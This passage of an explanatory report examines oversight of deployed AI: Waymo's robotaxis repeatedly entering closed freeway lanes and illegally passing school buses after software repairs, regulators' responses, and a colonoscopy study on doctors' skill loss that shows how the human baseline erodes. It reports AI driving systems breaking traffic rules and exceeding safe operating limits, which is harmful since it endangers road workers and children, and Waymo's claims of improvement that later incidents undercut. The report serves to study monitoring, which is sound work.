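The behaviour came back. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Soon afterwards, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on another freeway. California's ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, which also took its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

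Waymo's cars had 13 recorded entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. Without the freeway mileage for each period, these counts can't show whether the repair made entries less frequent, but entries did continue after it. A rule that suspended freeway driving after the second entry following the repair would have taken the cars off freeways by 6 November at the latest and prevented the three entries on 9 November.

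None of this contradicts Waymo's low rate of injury crashes. The 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions, so they added nothing to its crash count. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it is poor evidence about freeway driving. Even if entering work zones did kill people, the fleet's average might barely change. Suppose cars entered work zones 100 times a year and one entry in 500 killed a worker. That would add only one death every five years on average, but road workers would bear the entire risk.

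People drive into work zones too, and nobody has published a human rate for comparable incidents. California could still reasonably act without one because the fault had returned after a repair, every car ran the same software, and closing the freeways to Waymo's cars didn't stop its city service.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to freeways. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which amounts to going back a stage for one type of road. Regulators could set a numerical standard for the proof. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters with closures and no entries. Any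 entry the specialist had to prevent should count as an entry.

The school-bus recall followed a similar course. Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had reported making updates. Cameras on the buses could allow a proper comparison of how often human drivers and Waymo cars pass illegally per encounter on the same routes.

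NHTSA opened its inquiry into that repair on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents came after the repair, but that period was about four times as long as the time the faulty software had been on the road before it. The repair could therefore have reduced the rate of incidents even though more of them came afterwards. The inquiry needs the number of encounters with buses as well as the number of incidents.

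Sometimes the right response is to restrict the AI's use further while engineers work on a repair. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but didn't always stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the cars drove in bad weather.

### How the human baseline disappears

Monitoring can show that an AI has got worse, but showing that it still makes fewer errors than people requires a current human baseline, which is hard to get once people have stopped doing the task. An old baseline may have been measured with different patients or equipment, and a new one may come from people who are out of practice.

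In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss of skill at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

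| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

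Loss of skill is a plausible cause, but the study can't establish it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so other changes over the same period could explain the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over equal periods, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, and no independent test checked for this. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and a longer study would show whether the drop lasted.

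Whatever the cause, the result depends on the date of the baseline. The AI seemed to raise detection by 2.9 points compared with examinations without AI in the same months, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the doctors' earlier record. Chance could explain either difference, but a hospital that had kept only the later figures for examinations without AI would have had no reason to ask whether its doctors used to do better.

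The most direct remedy is to have people keep deciding a random share of cases without seeing the AI's answer. If the hospital in the earlier example did this for a tenth of its 10,000 scans, those scans would include about 100 cancers a year. If its radiologists missed 15, the 95% interval for their miss rate would run from about 9% to 23%. Three years of similar results would narrow it to between 11% and 19%, and several hospitals could pool their results to reach that precision sooner.

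At the miss rates in that example, this would mean people miss about five more cancers a year than the AI would on the same scans, but raise about nine fewer false alarms. The hospital can avoid most of the harm by having the radiologist record an answer first, then revealing the AI's answer before anyone acts on the radiologist's. The radiologist may be less careful knowing that the AI's answer will follow, so a few planted cases would help check for this.

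The choice of who does the reading also affects the comparison. If ten radiologists each read a tenth of their former workload, all ten may lose skill, which would make the AI appear to improve. One radiologist at full workload would stay in practice but might not be typical. Rotating several radiologists through periods of full-time reading is a reasonable compromise, and it keeps people available who can take over if the hospital has to switch the AI off.

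Driving has the opposite problem, because the human baseline could improve as driverless taxis replace people. If drunk and distracted drivers switched first, the remaining drivers would crash less often. The fleet could then have a higher crash rate than human drivers because it had taken the most dangerous ones off the road. A city should therefore keep the human crash rate from before the taxis arrived, adjust it for changes in roads and vehicles, and report the fleet's rate alongside both that figure and the current human rate.
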